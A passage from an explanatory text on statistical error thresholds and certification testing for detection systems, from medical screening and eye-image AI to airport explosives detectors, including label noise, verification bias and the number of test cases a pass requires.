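The engineer has to choose a threshold that puts the observed false-positive rate below the cap. Suppose the cap is 1% and she tests 1,000 non-targets. If she sets the threshold so that exactly ten score above it, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate will be higher about 58% of the time. For her to be 95% sure of staying within the cap, at most four can score above the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports that the common practice of limiting only the observed rate often yields true rates far above the cap, and offers a general method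 for choosing the stricter threshold.

Capping one error rate can make the other very large when the detector is weak. Under the bell-curve model, a violence predictor with the median AUC of 0.68 catches only about 8% of the violent people if it may falsely flag no more than 2% of the others. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates the same problem with COMPAS and proposes letting the system decline to decide some cases. This lowers both error rates among the cases it decides, but someone else must handle the rest.

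A cap also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if the legislator doesn't state one. The installed threshold, set by the 1% cap, minimizes expected harm at site A only if a miss is 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At site B a miss would have to be 15 times as bad, and at site C about 1,500 times. A legislator might find one of these ratios reasonable, but would have trouble defending all three when the miss and the false alarm are the same at each site. The best defence of a uniform cap is that it limits the risk to any innocent person, wherever they are, without weighing misses against false alarms.

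### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors face the same problem with a great many tests, and their usual tool is net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a firm's profit. The income is targets found, the expenditure is false alarms, and the exchange rate is F/M:

net benefit = share of cases that are flagged targets − share that are flagged non-targets × F/M

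The running example is prostate cancer. Men with a raised blood marker usually have a biopsy, which is invasive and painful, although in the example only 10% of them have the aggressive cancer that benefits from early treatment. Doctors could use a second test, with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to decide which men to biopsy. Among 1,000 men, it would find 40 of the 100 aggressive cancers and raise 90 false alarms.

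A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer is using a threshold probability of 10%. That makes a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The test's net benefit is then 40 − 90/9 = 30 cancers per 1,000 men, as good as finding 30 cancers with no false alarms at all. A biopsy for every man scores 100 − 900/9 = 0, no better than a biopsy for none. A decision curve repeats this sum at every threshold probability:

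| Threshold probability | False alarms as bad as one miss | Biopsy all | Use the test | Biopsy none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 18 | 0 |

The lines for testing and for giving everyone a biopsy cross at a threshold of about 7%. Below that threshold, where a miss is more than 13.5 times as bad as a biopsy, the patient should skip the test and have the biopsy. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy for this disease.

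Running the test is itself a burden, and they suggest accounting for it by subtracting 1/N from the net benefit, where N is the most people you would be willing to test to find one target if the test were perfect. At its best threshold, the example system has a net benefit at site C of about 5 targets per 100,000 cases. If the managers there would scan at most 10,000 people per target even with a perfect machine, the deduction is 10 per 100,000. The net benefit is then negative, so scanning is not worthwhile.

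The curve uses a system's probabilities without correcting them for miscalibration. If a developer divided every prediction by ten, a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests adding a second curve that shows the net benefit of the same scores if they were perfectly calibrated. The gap between the curves is the net benefit the developer could gain by recalibrating.

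Millard and colleagues also warn against adding up net benefit along the curve. The unit at every point is one target found, but finding a target may not be worth the same at every threshold. Older men have fewer years to gain from finding a prostate cancer and a higher risk of complications from the biopsy, so doctors use a higher threshold for them. A unit of net benefit at that threshold is worth less than a unit at the threshold for younger men. A certifier who averaged the two would be treating them as equal.

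### Cost curves

A decision curve holds the base rate fixed and varies the cost ratio. Engineers who know neither can use a cost curve, which Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, designed to cover both at once. The horizontal axis combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

πM ÷ [πM + (1 − π)F]

The vertical axis is the expected cost, as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. A system at a fixed threshold plots as a straight line from its false positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. For the example system as installed, the line runs from 0.01 to 0.10. Flagging nothing gives the diagonal that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives the diagonal that falls from 1 to 0.

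The installed system is worth having only where its line lies below both diagonals, which is between 0.011 and 0.908. Drummond and Holte call this the operating range. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, site B is at 0.34, well inside the range, and the system's cost there is 4% of the maximum, compared with 34% for flagging nothing. Site A, at 0.926, and site C, at 0.005, are both just outside the range.

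The same limits imply that the installed threshold is justified at site A only if a miss is less than 40 times as bad as a false alarm, and at site C only if it is more than 111 times as bad. Customers at the two sites who agree on the harm of each error therefore cannot both be right to use that threshold.

Researchers who report only total costs can miss that a classifier does worse than a program that gives every case the same answer. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published experiment that compared ways of training a classifier on sonar data, with one type of error weighted up to 10 times as heavily as the other. The 5-to-1 and 10-to-1 settings were outside the classifiers' operating range, so a program that gave every case the same answer would have beaten them there.

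### Averaging over base rates

A certifier who doesn't know where customers will install a system might still want one figure for comparing candidates. Flores and colleagues, who showed what is wrong with using the AUC for this, propose averaging the net benefit over a range of base rates. Experts choose the lowest and highest plausible base rates and fix the cost ratio, and the threshold changes to suit each base rate. The weighting is uniform in the log odds, so in a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

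That range happens to run from site B to site C. With the same 50-to-1 ratio and net benefit as Vickers and colleagues define it (Flores and colleagues credit correct rejections instead of penalizing false alarms), a perfect detector would have an average net benefit of 216 targets per 100,000 cases. The example system averages about 182 if its scores are well calibrated and each site adjusts the threshold accordingly.

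Unlike the AUC, this score lets the user choose the range of base rates. It also penalises poor calibration, because a system with inaccurate probabilities will set its thresholds in the wrong places. Poor separation and poor calibration are measured in the same unit, so a buyer can see which is the bigger problem. In the intensive-care records where the AUC favoured African American patients, the researchers averaged accuracy over a range of death rates and found it lower for those patients throughout, because poor calibration outweighed the better separation.

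Sites with many targets dominate the average, so a failure where targets are rare barely changes it. If every site kept the installed threshold, the example system would still average 174, only 8 less than with moving thresholds. But in about a sixth of the range, where fewer than one case in 4,500 is a target, switching the system off would be better. A certificate covers one fixed threshold, so the certifier should look at the whole curve and use the average to shortlist candidates. Flores and colleagues also keep the cost ratio fixed, because letting it vary along with the base rate leads to formulas they consider too opaque for practical use.

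### Who sets the ratio

Vickers and colleagues have the doctor choose the ratio after talking with the patient. A man with young children may want any lethal cancer found at once, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want a biopsy only if his risk is high. Evidence can narrow the choice, as in their example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of those who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose heart attack risk is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents heart attacks in 1% of people, the same share it harms. A drug twice as effective would lower the threshold to 5%.

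The patient in these examples bears the harm from both kinds of error. In airport screening and watch lists, by contrast, the passenger whom staff search or bar from a flight is seldom among those a missed attacker would harm. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, notes that somebody has to set the threshold for such systems and accept a trade-off, however accurate the algorithm is. The people affected by the threshold do not help set it, and they would disagree about where it should be if they did.

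Suppose that at site B the people likely to be flagged think a miss as bad as 5 false alarms, and the people who fear an attack think it as bad as 500. Each group has its own best threshold:

| Ratio | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 0.4% | 164 | 420 |
| 50 | 95% | 2.3% | 53 | 2,290 |
| 500 | 99% | 8.8% | 12 | 8,680 |

Each group, judging by its own ratio, finds the threshold in the middle row about twice as costly as the one it would have chosen. That looks like a fair compromise, but it depends on taking both groups' ratios at face value, and a group that expects a compromise has reason to exaggerate.

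Calculation can't settle whose ratio of error costs to use, but it can show which ratio a threshold implies. A vendor that ships a system with a default threshold has chosen a ratio for every site, and at site B the example system's default implies a ratio of 15. The vendor shouldn't make that choice, because it doesn't suffer the consequences of misses or false alarms. A regulator could require the certificate to state the implied ratio at several base rates, so that a police chief or hospital board would know which ratio they were adopting and could be asked to defend it.

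### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people will object that no number of prevented misses can outweigh wrongly detaining someone or killing a civilian, and that even putting a number on such a harm is a mistake. The mathematics can't accommodate such a harm. Drummond and Holte assume that all costs are finite. If a false alarm has infinite cost, the rule flags nobody, and if a miss has infinite cost, it flags everybody. If both costs are infinite, it gives no answer.

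One reply is to treat the objection as a limit on the calculation, which moral philosophers call a side constraint. The legislator first caps the rate at which the system may flag innocent people, and the operator then minimises cost within the cap. With the 50-to-1 ratio and a 2% cap, nothing changes at site C and little changes at site B. At site A the false positive rate falls from 13.5% to 2%, which spares about 9,200 people a false alarm and lets about 1,080 more targets through. Someone who believes in the constraint will say that respecting people requires accepting these extra misses, and that the large number of targets at site A does not reduce what the site owes to each non-target.

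Legislators who chose a 2% limit over 1% or 5% presumably considered how many misses each would cause, so the limit itself reflects a trade-off between errors. It still constrains operators, because once it is law, an operator who happens to face many targets, or who has come to fear them more, can't loosen it.

Another reply is to find out how much a decision depends on the disputed number. At site B the installed system beats both flagging everybody and flagging nobody at any ratio between 1.1 and 980, so people whose ratios differ a hundredfold can still agree to install it. At site C the decision depends on whether a miss is worse than 111 false alarms, and the parties will have to argue about that. If one detector makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, the parties can choose between them without a ratio.

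Researchers have begun to report results over a range of cost ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests a model on 569 samples and draws conclusions for thresholds from 5%, where a miss counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, to 30%, where it counts as much as 2.3. The model beat both referring everyone and referring no one over most of that range. For cases where the best choice changes within the range, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives scores that average the avoidable cost over only the ratios people consider plausible.

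A range of cost ratios will not persuade someone who accepts no false alarms, however many targets the detector misses. Only a false-alarm cap of zero would satisfy them, and where the scores of targets and non-targets overlap, a detector can guarantee that only by never flagging anything.

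## Defining targets and building the test

An error rate is the share of targets or non-targets that the system misclassifies, so a laboratory has to know which cases are which before it can measure one. In most fields, people label the cases using much the same evidence as the system, and they sometimes make mistakes.

### Who decides what a case is

The sample certificate used a panel of three specialists for each eye photograph. Many tests use fewer graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images and found that 29 were labelled by one grader, 43 by two, and 41 by three or more. The developers of the other 54 did not give a number.

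Members of a panel can also disagree. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists judged whether each of 335 patients had diabetic eye damage serious enough to refer, and they split two to one on 26 patients. An AI system, IDx-DR, matched the majority on 12 of these and the minority on 14, about what random guessing would produce.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out how disagreement among experts affects a score. If the reference label is the majority opinion, and 60% of experts hold it on a case, another expert with the same training will match the label about 60% of the time. They checked this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority on about 95% of the findings where all five agreed, and on 63% where the five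 split three to two.

Disagreement among experts also limits how well a system can score. Suppose 60% of all eye specialists would call a certain photograph a target. A panel of three, deciding by majority vote, will call it a target 65% of the time, so even a system that always gives the more popular answer will disagree with the panel on about a third of such photographs. If a fifth of the test set is like this and the rest is clear-cut, no system can expect to score above 93%.

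Disputed cases also make weak systems look good. When the X-rays clearly showed whether a patient had a tube or other medical device, the radiologists scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, and the AI models scored more than 0.20 lower. On disputed images the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76, so the models appeared to do better. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed. They also treat a senior adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way.

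Where possible, a reference standard that doesn't depend on the same image is better. A few of the eye datasets used the findings of a full examination through a widened pupil. For many targets no such examination exists, so the laboratory has to allow for its graders' mistakes.

### Correcting for a fallible grader

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for surveys that estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works for test labels too. Suppose one grader labels 20,000 eye photographs, and an earlier comparison with the panel showed that she marks 90% of true targets as targets but also marks 5% of non-targets. If π is the true share of targets, then

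share marked = 0.90 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives (share marked − 0.05) ÷ 0.85. The general form, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way, is

true share = (share marked + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the sensitivity and specificity are the grader's, not the system's.

Now let the example system read the same photographs, of which 2,000 are truly targets. It flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The laboratory, which has only the grader's marks to go by, sees this:

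| | Grader marks target | Grader marks non-target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 1,629 | 351 | 1,980 |
| System does not flag | 1,071 | 16,949 | 18,020 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

Measured against the grader's labels, the system has a sensitivity of 60% (1,629 ÷ 2,700) and a false positive rate of 2.0% (351 ÷ 17,300), and fails both of the certificate's limits. A flawless system would also fail, with a measured sensitivity of 67%, because 900 of the 2,700 items the grader labelled as targets are non-targets. She mislabels only one non-target in twenty, but there are nine times as many non-targets as targets.

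The laboratory can correct each row separately. The grader marked 82.3% of the flagged photographs as targets, so the true share of targets among them is (0.823 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 91%. That is 1,800 photographs. She marked 5.94% of the unflagged ones, which gives a true share of 1.1%, or 200 photographs. The system therefore actually caught 1,800 of the 2,000 targets and flagged 180 of the 18,000 non-targets.

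The divisor (0.85 here) measures how informative the grader's marks are. For a grader barely better than chance it might be 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share marked would move the estimate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability when language models grade the output of other AI systems. The old formula is now used with such graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals to it.

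In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. They used those two rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates held for all of them. The correction fails when a grader finds nothing, because the formula then returns zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by automated transaction agents in which the AI judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

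The formula also assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Suppose the same photographs are hard for both, and the grader overlooks half of the 200 targets the system missed. She still overlooks 200 targets in all, so her error rates haven't changed, but the formula now puts the system's sensitivity at 95%. Nothing in the table shows that this is wrong.

A system is likely to share mistakes with its test labels if it learned from labels of the same kind. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports an experiment in which 51 high-school students checked 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an AI system trained on other X-rays from the same public repository. Measured against the repository's labels, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The researchers then had one radiologist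 and two trainees grade the images afresh. Of the 25 knees labelled healthy, the panel agreed that only six were, thought 14 doubtful and found arthritis in five. It also thought nine of the 25 knees labelled arthritic were doubtful. On the 27 images that the panel could settle, the AI's help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that chance could explain.

The panel may not have been right either. Its members often disagreed before they conferred, and their grades were generally more severe than the repository's, so Baltay and colleagues present the panel's labels as a rival standard, not a proven improvement. The exercise still shows that a result may depend on who did the labelling. The simplest protection is to use graders who had no part in labelling the training data.

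### Checking only the flagged cases

A panel's time is expensive, and its reference test may be unpleasant. Few doctors would order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks clear, for example. Laboratories are therefore tempted to check mainly the cases that the system flagged, which causes what medical statisticians call verification bias. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

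At site B, the example system flags 900 targets and 990 non-targets, and leaves 100 targets and 98,010 non-targets unflagged. If the panel checks every flagged case but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, it will find about ten missed targets and 9,801 true non-targets. A laboratory that counts only the checked cases will then report a sensitivity of 99% (900 ÷ 910) and a false positive rate of 9% (990 ÷ 10,791), when the real figures are 90% and 1%. If the panel checks no unflagged cases, both rates come out at 100%. The Supreme Court made a similar criticism of police field records in *Harris*, since nobody searches the cars that the dog ignores.

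The repair is to count each checked, unflagged case ten times, because it stands for ten. This works if the panel picks those cases at random and finds enough misses. With ten misses the estimate is right, but chance could easily have produced five or sixteen, which would make the estimate 95% or 85%. Site C has a single missed target among some 99,000 unflagged cases. Nine times out of ten, a one-tenth sample won't include it, and the estimated sensitivity will be 100%. Otherwise the estimate will be 47%. The formula can therefore run with one checked miss, but its result is unreliable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations of this problem.

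Another way to save effort is to use a weaker reference standard for the cases that seem clear. A well-known American study compared scans for blood clots in the lung with angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers instead accepted a lack of evidence of a clot during follow-up.

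Some tests of eye-reading AI call in an adjudicator only when the system and the human grader disagree. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* accepted the grade as true, without adjudication, when the algorithm and the regional grader agreed. This does little harm if the two make unrelated mistakes. In the 20,000 photographs above, a perfect adjudicator who looked only at the 1,422 disagreements would then measure the system's sensitivity as 91% and its false positive rate as 0.95%. But if the grader overlooked every target that the system missed, the adjudicator would never see those photographs, and the measured sensitivity would be 100%. The remedy is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements as well.

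### Easy targets, extra targets and look-alikes

Even with perfect labels, a test set with the wrong mix of cases gives a misleading sensitivity. Sensitivity is an average over mild and severe targets, and severe ones are usually easier to detect, so it depends on the mix. Testers call this the spectrum effect. In *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*, researchers tested an AI system that reads heart traces for a narrowed valve on 5,425 patients. It detected 905 of the 1,095 people with moderate or severe narrowing, a sensitivity of 83%. It detected 94% of the severe cases and 71% of the moderate ones. The same system would score 92% on a test set where nine in ten targets were severe, as they might be among patients awaiting surgery, and about 74% on one where nine in ten were moderate.

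To keep the mix of test cases from making the system look better than it is, a certifier can fix the share of each severity level in advance and set an error limit for each level as well as for the average.

When targets are rare, test builders are under pressure to take whatever targets are available. A laboratory that wanted 400 targets from site C would have to collect four million cases. So test builders add extra targets, which they call enrichment. Enrichment doesn't change sensitivity or the false positive rate, but it raises PPV, so a certificate should not include a PPV from an enriched test.

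The added targets must also resemble those in the field. The easiest place to find diseased eyes is a hospital clinic, where the disease tends to be advanced, so careless enrichment introduces the spectrum effect. A vendor who knows that half the test cases are targets can also tune the threshold to that mix. The threshold that makes the fewest total errors on such a set gives the example system 96.4% sensitivity and a 3.6% false positive rate, which at site C would mean 3,600 false alarms per 100,000 cases.

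Non-targets need as much care, because most are nothing like a target but a few closely resemble one. Suppose the example system's 1% false positive rate combines a rate of 0.5% on ordinary non-targets with 10.5% on look-alikes, which are one non-target in twenty at the sites. A test without look-alikes would give a rate of 0.5%, and a test in which they were half the non-targets would give 5.5%. Both figures would be correct for their test sets, but to get the rate for the sites, the laboratory has to measure the two groups separately and weight each rate by how common that group is at the sites. If it doesn't know how common look-alikes are, it can at least publish both rates.

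Test builders sometimes deliberately choose hard cases. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test of AI systems that advise on cancer treatment, two oncologists labelled 50 cases without seeing the AI predictions or each other's answers. The researchers had picked 30 of the 50 because AI systems disagreed about them. Choosing cases this way helps show where experts and machines go wrong, but error rates on such a set can't be used as estimates of error rates in a clinic. The researchers had also consulted the 50 cases while developing their own system, so they do not present its agreement with the oncologists as validation on unseen data. A certifier should apply the same rule, since a developer who has studied the test cases can fit the system to them.

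### Cases the system declines to judge

Some photographs are too blurred to read, and many systems return "ungradable" for them instead of an answer. Human readers do this too, at rates that ranged from 3% to 27% in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. Clinics usually send patients with ungradable photographs for a full examination, because about half of them have significant eye disease.

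Suppose a system reads 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of which are targets, and abstains on 5,000, including 200 of the targets. Of the 800 targets it does judge, it flags 760. Of the 94,200 non-targets it judges, it flags 471. Its error rates depend on what the laboratory does with the abstentions:

| Treatment of abstentions | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 95% | 0.5% |
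| Counted as flags | 96% | 5.3% |
| Counted as not flagged | 76% | 0.5% |

The laboratory should count an abstention according to what will happen to the case. If the clinic refers every unreadable eye to a doctor, an abstention counts as a flag. If unreadable cases simply go through, it counts as a pass. The top row, which excludes abstentions, describes neither situation, but reporting results this way is common. The developers of the eye-screening algorithm above left out every image that either the algorithm or the human grader called ungradable. A vendor could improve the top row's results by having the system abstain more often, so a certificate also needs a limit on the abstention rate.

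It helps to give inconclusive cases their own line in the results table, alongside flagged and unflagged cases. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for a needle test for breast cancer, and also corrects for patients who never had the definitive test. The rule for what counts as unreadable should also be set before the test starts. In a field study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded image quality on a scale fixed in advance, without seeing the AI's results, and a senior eye doctor settled their disagreements.

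### Certifying explosives detectors

Explosives detection at American airports is a complete example, in which the government wrote the legal standard, the error limits and the test. Under the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, now part of the U.S. Code, the government may require airlines to use explosives detectors only after an official certifies that the equipment can find, "under realistic air carrier operating conditions", the kinds and amounts of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft. Outside scientists must help write the test. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was originally responsible for certification, but since 2001 the job has belonged to what is now the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

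Congress did not specify error rates, so the FAA had to set them. Its criteria, first issued in 1993 and amended in FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998), set a minimum detection rate for each category of bulk explosive, a minimum overall detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate, and a minimum speed of 450 bags an hour. Only the speed is public, because the FAA considered the other figures too useful to an attacker. The minimum for each category guards against passing a system that has a good average only because it finds the easy explosives. The machine has to meet the limits automatically, before any human looks at the bag.

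A minimum PPV would have been pointless here because hardly any bags contain bombs. The cap on false alarms reduces the staff time spent on them. At the example system's 1% false alarm rate, the 1.4 million checked bags that the TSA screened each day in 2019 would have produced 14,000 false alarms a day. The secrecy prevents anyone outside the government from working out how many false alarms the chosen limits imply are as bad as one missed bomb.

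The test originated in a protocol that consultants drafted for the FAA. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a revised version in 1993. The protocol's main provisions address the problems described above.

The FAA would test at a dedicated site, where it could use live explosives and keep traces of them from contaminating the results. The testers would put the explosives in the bags themselves, so they would know which bags contained them. They would use a standard set of about 1,000 bags drawn from lost luggage, with fixed proportions by material (cloth, plastic, leather and aluminium), season of clothing (spring, summer and winter) and weight (light, medium and heavy).

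The manufacturer could study the standard bags beforehand to calibrate the machine, but had to set the threshold before the test began. Nobody would tell the manufacturer how often explosives would appear or where in the bags they would be, so it could not take advantage of knowing how enriched the test was. Operators chosen by the FAA would run the machine, with any modem unplugged. An independent observer would comment on whether the testers followed the plan and on anything that might bias the result. The testers would also pass the same control bags through the machine at intervals to check that its readings had not drifted.

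The protocol's model scenario uses six groups of twenty bags, tested in pairs. The testers put an explosive in each bag of one group, mix those bags with the other group's, and run them all through the machine nine times, moving the explosive to a different position each time. Then they move the explosives to the other group's bags and repeat. After all three pairs, they have 1,080 readings of bags with explosives and 1,080 without. Every bag is tested both with and without an explosive, so a machine can't pass just because the explosives happened to be in bags that look odd for some other reason. But the 2,160 readings come from only 120 bags, so they cover much less variety than readings of 2,160 different bags would.

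The manufacturer also had to submit a curve showing how detection and false alarms changed with the threshold. For devices not yet up for certification, the protocol required testers to plot this curve from at least three thresholds. Certification would be pass or fail at one threshold, but the FAA could use the curve to turn away machines with little chance of passing and to see what would happen if an airport later moved the threshold.

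The National Research Council's *Testing Protocols and Performance Criteria* recommended that an outside organisation do the testing and report directly to the head of the FAA, because the agency had paid for the development of some of the technology and might seem to favour it. The second choice was an insulated group inside the agency. In the end the FAA's own Technical Center in Atlantic City did the work. The Council's committee could not write a general protocol for devices that detect explosives by their vapour, because no one could yet produce a known small amount of that vapour to test them with.

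### What a standard set of bags buys and loses

With a standard set of bags, the FAA could compare two machines fairly even if it tested them years apart. If one raised more false alarms, the reason couldn't be that it was tested on different luggage, such as bags from a ski resort. A manufacturer could also try its machine on the same bags beforehand and get a reasonable idea of the result.

The 1990 law called for realistic test conditions, but the bags the FAA used to measure false alarms left out many things that passengers pack, such as food and liquids. Stefani (1998), an official in the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, told Congress in *Aviation Security* that false alarm rates in airports ran as much as 169% above the certification standard, and blamed unrepresentative test bags. The FAA had no plans at the time to change its procedure. In 1999 the National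 Research Council's *Bulk Explosives Detection* recommended adding the missing items to the bags and looking into airport tests as part of certification.

It also criticised the test for counting an alarm on a bag containing an explosive as a detection even if a harmless object had set it off. The Council wanted testers to record whether the machine had picked out the right object. That changes the target from a bag to an object inside the bag, and it would lower the measured detection rate of any machine that sometimes succeeded by luck.

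The two error rates don't have to come from the same test. Detection should be measured in a laboratory, because it requires live explosives, which airports won't allow. False alarms should be measured on real luggage, and in an airport a tester can treat practically every alarm as false without opening the bag. The 1993 protocol already allowed testers to estimate false alarms from passengers' bags outside certification. Using those bags for certification too would have made the false-alarm test more realistic, which is where the standard bags were weakest, and kept the comparison between machines fair for detection, where fairness matters most. However, machines at different airports would have been tested on different luggage.

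### Machine-learning software in 2026

The laboratory in Atlantic City is now the Department of Homeland Security's Transportation Security Laboratory. Its director, Christopher Smith, says in AFCEA's *Advancing Passenger Safety* that the division running certification tests works for the TSA, not the vendor. The division also validates changes to machines already in airports, which matters more when developers keep retraining the software.

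In slides presented in 2008, DHS used the word "certification" only for checked-baggage systems, the subject of the 1990 law. In 2026, companies also use it for software that looks for prohibited items in carry-on bags. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that the TSA had certified its AI software for use with one scanner, the Analogic ConneCT. In August, Passenger Terminal Today reported a certification for Smiths Detection's machine-learning software, which works with the company's own scanners and directs operators to suspicious bags. Smiths Detection describes the level the software reached, 2AB, as the TSA's most rigorous explosives standard for checkpoints.

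In 1998 the FAA certified only complete systems, not components. SeeTrue's software and the scanner come from different companies, so the TSA now accepts a system in two parts, but the certificate still names the specific combination of software and scanner. That is sensible, because software trained on one scanner's images may have different error rates on another's.

The 1993 design let manufacturers study the standard bags, which was reasonable when calibration meant adjusting a few settings. But a neural network with millions of adjustable values could memorize the 1,000 bags, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how well it performs on new luggage. The certifier needs a second set of bags that no manufacturer has handled, and has to replace it from time to time because repeated attempts at the same test reveal information about it.

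That takes many images, and the TSA hopes to make some of them artificially. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a US government paper for a regional meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes using synthetic images both to train detection software and to add to certification testing. The government's strategy for testing such software, which is still in development, includes checking that an algorithm responds to the threat itself and not to irrelevant details, and that the training data cover a wide range of materials and passengers.

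Synthetic images come with perfect labels, and testers can produce as many rare cases as they like. But software trained on images from one generator may learn that generator's quirks and then pass a test made with the same generator. The 1993 protocol addressed a similar problem with the imitation explosives that testers use where live ones are forbidden. Testers had to place the real explosive and its imitation in the same position in the same bag, take ten readings of each, and reject the imitation if the readings differed by more than chance would explain. The 2026 paper has no such requirement for synthetic images, but a laboratory could apply the same rule by scanning a real bag and comparing the software's scores for the scan and its synthetic copy.

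## How many test cases a pass needs

Even a test set with sound labels and a realistic mix of cases is only a sample, so the sample certificate's limits are looser than the rates the system achieved in testing. If the example system raises ten false alarms on 1,000 non-targets, its observed rate is 1%, but a system with a true rate of 1.5% would raise ten or fewer in about 12% of such tests.

### From an observed rate to a bound

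Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Choose a possible true error rate p and work out how likely it is that n cases would produce k errors or fewer:

chance of k or fewer errors = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If p is low, ten false alarms in 1,000 would be no surprise, and as p rises, so few becomes less and less likely. The value of p at which the chance falls to 5% is the 95% upper bound. Three tests with the same observed rate have very different bounds:

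| False alarms | Non-targets tested | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.18% |

Only the last would meet the sample certificate's limit of 1.2%.

The bound is one-sided because a certifier only needs to rule out an error rate that is too high. Many papers report a two-sided 95% interval instead. That interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is a one-sided bound with 97.5% confidence. Some textbooks teach a shortcut that adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. The shortcut gives a bound of zero after any test with no errors, however few cases there were, so it is useless for rare errors.

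### Tests with no errors

With no errors at all, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. To show that the false positive rate is below a limit, the laboratory needs enough non-targets to make a clean run unlikely at that limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − limit)

The result is close to 3 divided by the limit, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the laboratory decides beforehand to tolerate one or two false alarms, it needs more cases:

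| Limit on false positive rate | No false alarms | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Allowing one false alarm raises the number of cases required by more than half, and allowing two more than doubles it. The laboratory also has to choose its column before the test. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, sees one false alarm and tests another 174 to reach the 473 in the next column. A system with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1% would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would be 7.6% instead of 5%.

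### Passing a bad system, failing a good one

The 5% limits the risk of passing a bad system. It doesn't limit the risk of failing a good one, which can be very high in a small test. Take a limit of 1% and compare the test of 299 non-targets, with no false alarms allowed, with a test of 1,941 that allows twelve:

| True false positive rate | Passes the test of 299 | Passes the test of 1,941 |
|---|---|---|
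| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |

The two tests protect the public equally well, but a system with half the permitted error rate would fail the smaller one almost four times out of five. The smaller test suits only a system whose error rate is far below the limit.

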